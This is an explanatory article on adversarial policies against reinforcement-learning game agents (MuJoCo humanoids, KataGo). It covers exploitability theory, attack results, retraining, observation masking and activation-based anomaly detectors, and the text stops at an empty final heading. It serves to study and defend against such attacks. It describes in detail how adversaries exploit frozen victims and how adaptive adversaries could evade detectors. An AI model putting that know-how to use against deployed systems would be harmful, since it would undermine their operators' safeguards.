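# Detecting adversarial opponents and switching to fallback policies in competitive games

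## What is an adversarial opponent, and why look for defences other than retraining?

An adversarial opponent is a game-playing program trained to beat one particular program, whether or not it plays the game well. The target has usually been trained by reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error from rewards, and may be very strong against everyone else. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, gave the first clear demonstration with simulated humanoid robots. In a blocking contest, their adversarial opponents won most games while lying on the floor, without touching the other robot. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, later trained adversarial opponents that beat Go programs stronger than any human.

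The program under attack is the victim. The adversary is an opponent trained against it, while a normal opponent is trained to play the game well, like those the victim met in its own training. The obvious defence is to retrain the victim against the adversary. Other defences leave the victim unchanged and add components that detect abnormal opponents and change how the agent plays against them. The case for these defences rests largely on the results of retraining.

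### Exploitability

Most of the research concerns two-player zero-sum Markov games. Such a game has a set of states (for two robots, the positions and velocities of all their joints) and a set of actions for each player. At every step both players act, a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives a reward, with one player's gain equal to the other's loss. A policy is a rule that maps what a player has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions.

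Write v(π, ρ) for the total reward that the first player can expect with policy π against an opponent with policy ρ. The value of the game, in the standard definition that Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out, is

v* = max_π min_ρ v(π, ρ) = min_ρ max_π v(π, ρ).

The middle expression is the most that the first player can guarantee if the opponent always finds the worst reply. The right-hand one is the least to which the opponent can hold the first player. In these games the two are equal. An equilibrium policy is one that secures the guarantee: it earns at least v* on average, whoever the opponent is. Any other policy has some opponent against which it earns less, and its exploitability is the size of the shortfall against the worst of them:

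exploitability(π) = v* − min_ρ v(π, ρ).

Definitions of exploitability differ slightly. Timbers and colleagues average the two players' shortfalls, while *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds them up. Here only the victim is under attack, so the version for a single policy is the useful one.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0, because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even against any opponent. Another player might pick rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds against this player, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so the player averages −0.25 a round. The player would average 0 against constant rock and +0.25 against constant scissors. Constant paper is therefore the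 worst case for this player, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

The paper-player loses every round to anyone who always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the maximum. It is a simple example of an adversary because it plays badly in general and its only strength is beating rock.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in large games, because doing so requires a pass through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues estimate that heads-up no-limit poker has about 10^160 decision points. They also point out that exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is to find a way to win. A strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, but a win against the first is much harder to find. Researchers therefore report how much training the attacker needed alongside its win rate.

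### Why a fixed victim is easy to train against

Suppose the victim's policy π_v never changes. From the attacker's chair the victim is then part of the scenery, like gravity. If the attacker takes action a in state s, the chance of landing in state s′ is

T_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where T is the transition function of the original game and the sum runs over the victim's possible actions b. This describes a single-player problem, and any standard learning algorithm can work on it. In code the change takes a few lines. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent reimplementation of the attack, wraps the two-player game in a function that accepts the attacker's action, looks up the victim's action, and returns only the attacker's observation and reward.

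The optimal solution to this single-player problem is the victim's worst opponent. A learning algorithm generally finds a weaker one, so a trained adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit.

The assumption of a fixed victim is realistic in some settings. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training does not introduce new faults.

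Attackers differ in how much of the victim they can inspect. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker black-box access. It could play unlimited games against the victim and see the victim's actions, but not its network's weights or activations (the numbers that the network's units output as they process an observation). *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also withholds the network's architecture and the rewards used to train the victim, though its attacker still observes the full state of the game.

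Wang and colleagues use "gray-box access" to mean that the attacker can run the victim's network on any input, including positions that have never come up in play, but cannot see its weights. Their Go adversary needs this access because it searches through possible continuations and queries the victim's network for the likely replies. The terms are not standardized, and Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, use "grey-box" for roughly what the 2019 work called "black-box".

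An attacker with white-box access can see the victim's internal workings. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested how much this helps in a simulated football game with 20 victims. At every timestep (one tick of the simulation), some adversaries received the victim's activations as well as the state of the pitch. After 5 million timesteps of training, they did as well as black-box adversaries did after 50 million. Some of the defences discussed later check the victim's activations for signs of trouble, and a white-box attacker can read those activations too.

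### The robot games and the attack

The standard test bed is a set of contests that Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). Each player is either a humanoid with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with 8.

In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by reaching the finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between ants. Each player observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Unless an adversary touches the victim or the ball, it can influence the victim only through the joint positions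 that the victim observes.

Bansal and colleagues trained their players in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, with each player facing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. A blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing otherwise, so the runner probably had little practice against blockers that lay down on purpose.

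Gleave and colleagues used these ready-made players as victims. They trained each adversary with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that updates a policy after each batch of games, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of a game it won and a negative one after a loss or a draw, with no bonus for staying upright. Training lasted 20 million timesteps, between 1.5% and 2.9% of the number used to train the victims, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, they trained adversaries from five random seeds, kept the best one and tested it over 1,000 games.

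In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker against the same runner. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted heap, and the runner fell over despite having an open path to the line.

Results in the other games were more mixed. In Kick and Defend, an adversarial goalkeeper won 93% of games, compared with 80% for a normal one, according to Gleave's (2023) lecture slides in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. In Sumo Humans, an adversary loses at once if it falls, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the number of joint positions the adversary controls matters, which is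 24 for a humanoid and 15 for an ant.

Later repetitions found the same effect at different strengths. The independent reimplementation won 71% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend, but had no success in Sumo Ants. Zheng and colleagues reran the original attack as a baseline and won 59.64% and 47.02% in the first two games. Picking the best of five seeds may account for part of the gap. Their own, stronger attack also rewards the adversary for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. It won 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass by moving to intercept the runner, which is close to real blocking. A successful adversary therefore need not behave absurdly, so a defence that relies on absurd behaviour could miss it.

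Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behaviour would defeat the victim by using two crude opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force and lay limp. Both were well outside what the victim met in training. They won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. In Kick and Defend, where the kicker can miss whatever the goalkeeper does, they won 30% to 50%, still far below the adversary. The reimplementation gave similar results for You Shall Not Pass, where the runner beat the random opponent in 98.4% of games and the limp one in 98.8%.

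So unfamiliarity alone does not explain the wins. The adversary has found particular body positions, among a huge number of strange ones, that make this victim's network produce bad actions. The runner wins almost every game once it can no longer see the adversary, and its activations during an attack differ markedly from those in normal play, which are both consistent with this explanation. A detector that responds to anything unfamiliar will also raise an alarm against opponents, such as the crude ones, that the victim would have beaten anyway.

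The result also shows that self-play had not brought the original policies to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The blocker's side gained 39 percentage points by swapping its normal policy for the adversarial one. Czempin and Gleave think self-play tends to stop at local equilibria, where small changes to either policy bring no gain but a policy learned from scratch may still do much better.

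### What retraining achieves

Gleave and colleagues tried the natural remedy of fine-tuning the You Shall Not Pass runner, which means continuing its training from the existing weights. They trained one version against only the adversary and another against either the adversary or the normal blocker, picked at random at the start of each game. The fine-tuning lasted 20 million timesteps, as much experience as the adversary had (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*).

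Both versions of the runner learned to handle the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But the runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. The runner trained against a mix of opponents kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker now beat it in 57% of games, up from 48%.

They then repeated the attack by training new adversaries from scratch against the fine-tuned runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had. The new adversary won 88% of games against the retrained runner, according to Gleave's slides, and 76% against the original runner. Unlike the first adversary, it won by lying across the runner's path and tripping it.

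Even after retraining, the runner lost nearly nine games in ten to an opponent that had only a small fraction of its training. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) still took the hopeful view that retraining had forced the adversary back to ordinary dirty tricks, the sort human players use. Gleave and colleagues also thought the defence worth scaling up. This optimism has some basis, since tripping is at least a recognisable way to stop a runner.

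More rounds of retraining have not removed the vulnerability. *Defending against adversarial policies*, an account of an internship project on the same game, alternated long periods of training for the runner and for its opponents, with a normal blocker in half of the runner's games. New adversaries kept appearing, including one that did the splits and one that threw itself on its back. Some won by knocking the runner down and others won without any contact. The win table contained cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on back to A, although some of these advantages were weak. When the runner faced five adversaries and the normal blocker together, it generally lost.

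Training against a larger population of opponents makes agents harder to exploit, but it takes more compute. Czempin and Gleave trained agents against as many as 80 opponents at once in Laser Tag, a simple grid game, and attackers needed more timesteps to find a winning policy as the population grew. Training with n opponents takes n + 1 times the compute of self-play, or 81 times for 80 opponents. In their second game, they saw no significant gain beyond two opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds lower exploitability in agents trained against populations, as measured by a PPO attacker trained to convergence against each fixed policy. However, it compares them with an agent pretrained in a single-player setting, which is a weak baseline.

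There is little evidence that retraining works in other settings. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that simple retraining did not stop its attacks in games with several parties. It also reports that PATROL, a more elaborate retraining method, worked only in zero-sum games with one victim and one adversary, and required advance knowledge of the attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for Go, two of them forms of adversarial training, and none withstood newly trained adversaries.

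Retraining still protects well against attacks the defender has already seen, and it can make new ones harder to develop. But it also changes the weights of an already tested system, with side effects on normal play, and the next adversary may take only a few hours to train. These are decent reasons to look for defences that leave the weights unchanged.

### Signal, decision rule, response

A defence of that kind needs a signal, a detector and a response. The signal might come from the victim's activations or from the opponent's movements. The detector uses it to decide during play whether to raise an alarm, typically by comparing a score with a threshold. After an alarm, the agent switches to a fallback policy, which should be harder to exploit even if it plays less well against normal opponents. *Know Your Enemy* (2023) combined all three parts. Its classifier treated play as a time series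 and recognised adversaries with about 98% accuracy, including live at each timestep. A reaction based on the classifier's output raised the win rate against them by about 17%.

The victim, the detector and the fallback policy together make up one combined policy. Let h_t stand for everything the agent has observed and done up to step t, o_t for its current observation, and τ for the step at which the detector raises the alarm. With victim policy π_v and fallback policy π_f, the combined policy σ is

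σ(a | h_t) = π_v(a | o_t) if t < τ, and π_f(a | o_t) if t ≥ τ.

The rock-lover from earlier could use a fallback policy. Suppose it counts its opponent's moves and, after 20 rounds of nothing but paper, switches permanently to playing each move a third of the time. The paper-player then earns an average total of 5 points over those 20 rounds and an average of zero after that. The fallback in this game is an equilibrium policy, so switching to it is safe whatever triggers the switch. In the robot games, no equilibrium policy is available, and any fallback will have weaknesses.

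Although σ depends on the history of play, it is still a fixed rule, so its exploitability is v* − min_ρ v(σ, ρ), as for any other policy. The minimum covers opponents that evade the detector and opponents that trigger it on purpose because they would rather face the fallback. An attacker can treat σ as part of the environment, just as it did the victim, provided that the state includes the detector's memory. An adversary trained this way, against the combined policy rather than the victim alone, is an adaptive adversary. Success against an adversary trained only on the victim is weak evidence of how σ would do against an adaptive one, just as the fine-tuned runner's success against its first adversary was weak evidence of how it would do against the second.

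## Why does hiding the opponent protect the victim?

In the robot games, the simplest fallback policy is the victim itself with its view of the opponent replaced by a constant. Gleave and colleagues call this a masked victim, and they built it mainly to find out how the adversary wins.

### Overwriting part of the observation

At every step the victim's network receives a long list of numbers. Some describe its own body (o_self), some describe the opponent's (o_opp), and in some games others describe objects such as a ball (o_obj). The masked policy π_m is the victim's policy π_v with one group of numbers overwritten:

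π_m(a | o_self, o_opp, o_obj) = π_v(a | o_self, c, o_obj),

where c is a constant. The weights stay as they were. Gleave and colleagues set c to a typical position of the opponent at the start of a game. The choice matters, because a row of zeros could amount to a body position that the network never met in training, which is the very problem the mask is supposed to remove.

The masked victim still observes everything about its own body, as Gleave and colleagues show in a diagram of the set-up, and in Kick and Defend it also observes the ball. Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*, report that the kicker's observation in that game has 384 entries. Their program stores the goalkeeper's first position and gives it to the kicker in place of the current one. The victim still gets some information about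 its opponent, because a shove changes the contact forces and the victim's own velocity.

When the observation gives the opponent's position relative to the victim, a mask that holds the opponent in one place has to update the input as the victim moves. Suppose the goalkeeper starts 10 metres ahead of the kicker, who then runs 4 metres forward. A mask that keeps the goalkeeper at its starting spot has to change the input to 6 metres. A mask that leaves the input at 10 metres makes the goalkeeper appear to back away as fast as the kicker approaches. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a reimplementation, reports that the original experiments used the first kind of mask. The reimplementation used the second, on the grounds that updating the value is implausible when the environment is a black box. That objection seems too strict, because the update requires only the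 victim's own movement, which the victim observes.

### What masking did to the win rates

Gleave and colleagues ran the same adversary and the same normal blocker against both versions of the runner in You Shall Not Pass.

| Opponent | Wins against the normal victim | Wins against the masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The physics, the runner's weights and the adversary are the same in both columns. If the adversary had been winning by getting in the way or knocking the runner over, it would have kept winning even when hidden. Instead its win rate collapsed, so it must have been winning through the effect of its body position on the inputs to the runner's network.

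The reimplementation produced the same result in this game. Against the adversary, its runner won 30.1% of games with full sight and 99.4% with the mask. The masked runner won 98.8% against a robot that lay limp, so the adversary was no more of an obstacle than the limp robot once the runner couldn't see it.

The results also form a loop. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because players in the human versions of these contests rank fairly clearly by skill, and professionals reliably beat amateurs.

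For the other games, they report a similar but less clear-cut trend. It did not appear in the reimplementation, which used a cruder mask. In Kick and Defend, the reimplementation's three kickers won 38.4%, 33.0% and 17.8% of games against their own adversaries without the mask, and 37.5%, 2.3% and 0.4% with it. Masking also cut the first kicker's win rate against a normal goalkeeper from 58.1% to 4.2%. Oddly, it raised the third kicker's win rate from 16.8% to 58.8% against an adversary trained on a different kicker. In Sumo Ants, masking roughly halved the victims' win rates against their own adversaries, from 60–69% to 27–33%.

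The reimplementation's tables and text disagree in places, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, the size of the drop suggests that the details of a mask matter a lot. Caulfield Curley and colleagues did see an improvement in Kick and Defend with a mask that a detector switched on partway through the game.

### An untested worst case

The adversary in that test had trained against the unmasked runner, and the mask blocked its only means of attack, so the 99% is not a good measure of how robust the masked runner is.

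No published experiment seems to have trained an adversary against a masked victim, but there are reasons to expect that such an adversary would do well. A runner that cannot see the blocker cannot dodge it. The blocker can change the runner's path only through contact, so it faces a target on a nearly fixed course.

The existing results limit how far masking has reduced the runner's exploitability. The worst opponent in the table for the normal runner wins 86% of games, while the worst for the masked runner, the ordinary blocker, wins 78% without having trained against a masked runner. By this measure, masking improved the runner's worst known result by 8 percentage points, and an attacker could erase that gain with a few hours of training.

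### Why less information can help a learned policy

For an ideal decision-maker, free information never hurts on average. Gleave and colleagues contrast their result with this principle, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let u(a, θ) be the payoff from action a when the unknown state of the world is θ, and let x be an observation that the agent may look at before it acts. Then

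E_x[ max_a E[u(a, θ) | x] ] ≥ max_a E[u(a, θ)].

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each observation, while on the right it picks one action without observing anything. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that observes can still take the right-hand action whatever it sees.

If a goalkeeper covers the left side 60% of the time on penalty kicks and the right side otherwise, a kicker who doesn't look should shoot right, and scores 60% of the time. A kicker who looks can shoot at the open side every time.

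In a zero-sum game, seeing a hostile opponent does not lower the worst-case result an ideal player can guarantee, because the player can always choose a policy that ignores the observation. An equilibrium policy with full sight would therefore do at least as well in the worst case as any masked policy.

A trained network, by contrast, is a fixed function f from observations to actions. It does not work out the best action for each observation, so its expected payoff is E[u(f(x), θ)], with no maximum inside the expectation. Training makes f(x) good for observations that came up often, but does little to improve it for the rest. Suppose the kicker's network responds perfectly when the goalkeeper is on the left or right, but makes the kicker stumble when the goalkeeper is upside down on the grass. An adversary can then lie upside down in every game, and a kicker who sees this never scores. A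 blindfolded kicker would shoot right as usual and score unless the goalkeeper happened to be lying there.

Masking prevents the opponent from choosing part of the network's input. It also removes any benefit the network got from that input against normal opponents, which for the runner was 31 percentage points.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) gives an unusually clean example, because information about the other agent is no use to the victim in its game. A robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walks on the other side of a road that neither can cross, so the human can't touch the robot or the boxes. The robot observes the full state of the game as a handful of numbers: the coordinates of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent is holding.

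Lim and Soh trained five robots for 800,000 steps each alongside a human that moved at random. All five then earned close to the maximum return of 6 points. Next they trained adversarial humans to minimize the robots' returns. The average return fell by as much as 126%, to below zero, which is possible because the robot receives a small penalty for every step it takes to finish. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot froze on its way to the second box until time ran out.

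An ideal robot would have ignored the human. The simplest way for a network to do this is to shrink the weights on the human's coordinates to zero, in effect learning to mask them. Lim and Soh found that these weights did not shrink to zero during training. Training put no pressure on them to do so, because the human's random steps kept it within a small part of the map and its position rarely did any harm.

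They then trained new robots with a human that covered much more ground because it walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning. The effect disappeared, with average returns between 5.27 and 5.60 against every adversary, but the weights on the human's position still did not go to zero. Lim and Soh suspect that these robots had learned to respond correctly wherever the human stood, though they did not test this. The result supports the view that the effect comes from situations missing from the network's training, and that seeing the opponent is harmful only in those situations.

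### The number of dimensions an adversary controls

If the adversary works through the victim's inputs, controlling more of them should make its job easier. Gleave and colleagues suspected this from theoretical results about image classifiers, and tested it by comparing the two sumo games. Adversaries won between 44% and 87% of games in Sumo Humans, where they controlled 24 inputs, but at most 12% in Sumo Ants, where they controlled 15.

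The comparison fits the hypothesis but does not test it in isolation, because the two games differ in much more than the number of joints. An ant stands on four legs and is harder to topple than a humanoid, so a bad action does it less harm. The victims were also separately trained networks, and the win rates against humanoids vary by 43 percentage points even when the number of dimensions is fixed at 24.

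The box-carrying robot is evidence against any simple version of the claim, because its adversary controlled little more than two coordinates and still brought the robot to a halt. Controlling many dimensions probably helps an attacker, but limiting the attacker to a few does not protect the victim. A better experiment would keep the same humanoid bodies and mask a growing share of the opponent's joints, training a new adversary each time. This would also show whether a partial mask can keep most of the protection while doing less harm to the victim's normal play.

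### Repairing observations, and hiding the victim from the attacker

Masking discards all information about the opponent's position. A less drastic approach is to replace suspicious observations with corrected ones. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system for simulated robots. Like masking, the system leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

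Xiong and colleagues' attacker instead tampers directly with the victim's sensor readings, adding noise small enough that the false observation stays within a fixed distance ε of the true one. The defence uses two networks. The first learns to compress and reconstruct sequences of normal observations. If any entry in the reconstruction differs from the input by more than a threshold, the system treats the observation as an anomaly. The second network then estimates the true observation from the recent history, and the policy acts on that estimate. Xiong and colleagues trained the second network by recording normal play, running attacks on the recordings, and having the network recover the originals. Under attack, the system did about as well as policies hardened by adversarial training, and the defence did not reduce performance when there was no attack.

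The second network has nothing to recover against an adversarial opponent, because the victim accurately observes the adversary lying on the floor. A network that recovered the true observation perfectly would return the same harmful numbers. One that pulled every input towards normal play might instead show the victim a made-up standing opponent, which would work as a kind of moving mask. That could be worth trying, but it would be a different defence from the one Xiong and colleagues tested.

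Another possibility is to restrict what the attacker can see. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai et al., 2024) trained adversaries under this restriction in simple two-dimensional pursuit games, where the victims are a team of predators and the attacker controls the prey. With two prey and three predators, the predators made a catch in 90% of games against prey that followed a simple fixed rule. They made a catch in 57.9% of games against adversarial prey that failed to observe each predator a quarter of the time, and still only 63.8% when the prey could not observe the predators at all.

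Losing a little information even helped the attacker. Prey with a complete view were caught more often, in 62.6% of games. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simpler input, an advantage that a masked victim also has.

These adversaries mostly fled to the edge of the map at top speed, which is a reasonable way to avoid capture and need not involve confusing the predators. But they were somewhat specialised. Predators that followed fixed rules caught them slightly more often than they caught the rule-following prey.

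The predators in these experiments observed the full state of the game, except in a second game with a forest that hides anyone inside it from every predator but the leader. The attack cut the predators' performance in that game to 59% of its normal level, but the prey didn't use the forest, so the result is weak evidence about victims with restricted sight.

### Where masking cannot help

Masking only blocks attacks that work through what the victim sees of its opponent, so the opponent can still attack through physical contact. The adversary that tripped the retrained runner would be just as effective if the runner couldn't see it. An opponent that knows about the mask might even trigger it on purpose.

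How much worse a victim performs when it can't see its opponent also depends on the task. A runner can, at least sometimes, reach the line without looking at the blocker, and the box-carrying robot would lose nothing, but a sumo wrestler or a predator has to know where its opponent is. Gleave does not recommend blinding a victim permanently, because it would play worse in normal games.

Masking the opponent does not make sense in Go. The adversary described on the project website *Adversarial policies in Go* beats the program KataGo in 97.3% of games, at a setting where KataGo plays at a superhuman level. This adversary too works purely through what the victim observes, since a Go player can only place stones. But those stones determine which moves are legal and which groups are alive, so a program that could not see them could not play the game properly. A Go program under attack therefore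 needs a fallback that uses the same stones as input but evaluates the position better.

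## Does an adversarial opponent leave a trace in the victim's activations?

A masked victim plays worse against normal opponents, so the agent should switch the mask on only when it detects an attack. The victim's activations may help it do so. If an adversary wins by causing network states that were rare in training, the activations should look unusual during the attack, and a program can read them without changing any weights.

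### Turning a density model into a detector

A density model is a formula that gives high values where data points are common and low values where they are rare. The defender can build a detector from one without any examples of adversaries, by recording the victim's activations at every timestep of many games against normal opponents and fitting the model to them. During a new game, the detector computes the logarithm of the density at the current activations, called their log-likelihood, and raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold. The defender chooses the threshold using separate normal games, because a model usually gives higher likelihoods to the data it was fitted to than to new data.

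A Gaussian mixture is a density model that adds up several bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = Σ_k w_k · N(x; μ_k, C_k).

Here x is the list of activations, and N(x; μ_k, C_k) is the density of a cloud centred at μ_k. The covariance matrix C_k sets the cloud's width in each direction and describes which activations tend to rise and fall together. The weights w_k add up to 1.

For example, a single unit's activation in normal play might be close to 0 half the time and close to 4 the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 around each value. Under this distribution, the log-likelihood is −1.6 at 0, −2.9 at 2 and −9.6 at 8. A threshold of −4.3 would flag one normal timestep in a hundred, and it would flag an activation of 8 but not one of 2. A single bell curve would fit these data badly because it would peak at 2, where few activations fall.

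A false-alarm rate of 1% per timestep is far too high for a whole game. If timesteps were independent, a normal game of 200 timesteps would produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time (1 − 0.99^200). Neighbouring timesteps resemble each other, so the true rate would be lower, but it is safer to set the alarm threshold using whole games. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) do this for single-player tasks in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They find the highest value a running anomaly score reaches in each held-out normal episode, then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these peaks, 1% in their experiments, exceeds it.

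### The Gaussian mixture analysis

Gleave and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to the activations of their robot victims. For each timestep, they joined the outputs of two 64-unit layers in the victim's policy network into a list of 128 numbers. They recorded 20,000 timesteps against each opponent, fitted the model to play against one normal opponent, and held out further play against the same opponent for validation. After trying between 5 and 80 Gaussians, they settled on 20 with full covariance matrices, which allow for correlations between any two units. The model is large for the data, since each matrix has 8,256 separate entries and the mixture has about 168,000 parameters.

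The victim's activations had the lowest average log-likelihood when it played the adversary, and only slightly higher when its opponent moved at random. Against normal opponents that the model had not seen, the average was almost as high as on the validation data in most games. In Sumo Humans, however, it was as low as against random play, so a detector sensitive enough to catch random play would also raise false alarms against competent wrestlers. Fitting the model to a wider range of normal opponents might help, though it would also widen the range of activations that pass as normal.

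The score for random play is a more basic problem, because the random opponent almost never wins outside Kick and Defend. The log-likelihood therefore seems to measure how unfamiliar the situation is, and gives little information about whether the victim is in danger of losing. Training on examples of adversaries does not fully solve this. A classifier that Caulfield Curley and colleagues trained on activations told adversarial from random play with only 68% accuracy.

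The activations depend on the victim's own body as well as the opponent's, and a runner that has fallen over gives its network unusual joint positions whoever it is playing. Some of the activations' low scores against the adversary could therefore result from the runner having already fallen, which would make them useless as a warning. Results against the random opponent suggest that falls are not the whole explanation, because the runner nearly always reaches the line and its activations still score low. Restricting the analysis to the timesteps before the fall would give a clearer answer.

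Gleave and colleagues compared averages. They did not set a threshold, measure false alarms or run a detector during play. Individual timesteps can overlap heavily even when the averages clearly differ. Suppose that normal timesteps average −100 and adversarial ones −110, both with a standard deviation of 20. With 20,000 timesteps per opponent, the margin of error on each average would be about 0.3, so the gap would be easy to see on a chart. But a randomly chosen adversarial timestep would score lower than a randomly chosen normal one only 64% of the time.

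That probability is called the AUROC, the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the same example, the total score over 100 independent timesteps would separate the two opponents almost perfectly. A weak signal at each timestep may therefore be enough if the detector can collect scores over many timesteps before it has to decide.

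### Why t-SNE pictures cannot settle the question

Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. For one kicker in Kick and Defend, the activations against the adversary, the random opponent and the normal goalkeeper formed clearly separate groups, and those against the adversary were the most spread out. But Caulfield Curley and colleagues made a t-SNE plot for the same game and found "significant overlap" between adversarial and normal activations.

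Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Gleave and colleagues plotted a single victim. They tried eight values of perplexity, which controls roughly how many neighbours count for each point, and chose 250 because it gave the clearest picture. Caulfield Curley and colleagues collected games between three kickers and three adversarial goalkeepers in every combination, so two-thirds of the pairings put an adversary against a kicker it had not trained on. A plot that pooled these games would combine activations from three different networks and include many attacks that may not have worked.

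Even on identical data, though, t-SNE is a poor guide to separability. It starts by converting the distances d_ij between data points into neighbour probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2s_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2s_i²),

where the sum runs over all points other than i, and s_i is a scale that depends on the perplexity. It then looks for an arrangement on the page that gives similar probabilities. Adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(−c / 2s_i²), which cancels out. The picture stays the same.

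*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact to show that the strength of clusters in a plot is little evidence of their strength in the data. Suppose that squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters are now barely separated in the data, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same plot.

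t-SNE can also hide structure that exists in the data. Bergam and colleagues made two visible clusters disappear by adding one point at the centre of a high-dimensional dataset. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often landed among the ordinary points. A t-SNE plot may therefore fail to reveal abnormal activations.

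A fairer test of separability is to score games the model has not seen and report the AUROC or the false-alarm rate. Although Caulfield Curley and colleagues' plot showed overlap, a classifier reliably identified the opponent when given the activations of whole games in sequence.

### The comparison inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues found that the network of the Go program KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop, and they looked for where in the network this happens. They built pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, with the loop complete in one and broken in the other. The change had little or no effect on the score and didn't alter the best move or which groups were alive, so any large difference in activations probably came from the loop itself.

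Each layer examined has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed between the two positions across the entire board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in three pairs of positions: one built by hand, one from a human's game against KataGo and one adapted from a game against the adversary. The contrast was fainter in the adapted pair, where the looped group was safe.

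When Wang and colleagues used a control pair with the loop broken in both positions, the channels no longer stood out. They also found that the same channels differed between the original network and a later version trained on looped groups. However, the two networks also differed several layers earlier, so the error may not start at layer 26.

So at least one exploit leaves a clear and very specific trace. A detector could watch those channels, but the evidence comes from a handful of positions, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the channels react in ordinary games. Such a detector would also cover only this exploit.

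Wang and colleagues could find the channels only because they knew which stone to move. Defenders who don't know the exploit have no pair of positions to compare, so they have to treat every channel as a possible warning. KataGo's network has about 10,000 channels in the layers they examined. If each one gave a false alarm on one normal position in a thousand, about ten would do so on a typical normal position. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it could hide a real signal that appears in only two or three channels.

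*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar problem in image classifiers. The researchers scored each image by how far its activations were from those of the training data. Using examples of the unfamiliar images to select the most informative activation directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A defender who tunes a detector to a known exploit may likewise make it worse at detecting other exploits.

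Sometimes the activations contain no useful features to select. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them similar activations, and the distance score had an AUROC of only 0.537. A detector for a game-playing network could fail in the same way if the network processes a dangerous position exactly as it would a safe one. KataGo's network does respond differently to closed loops, but it may not respond differently to the next exploit.

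### Tests on other reinforcement learning agents

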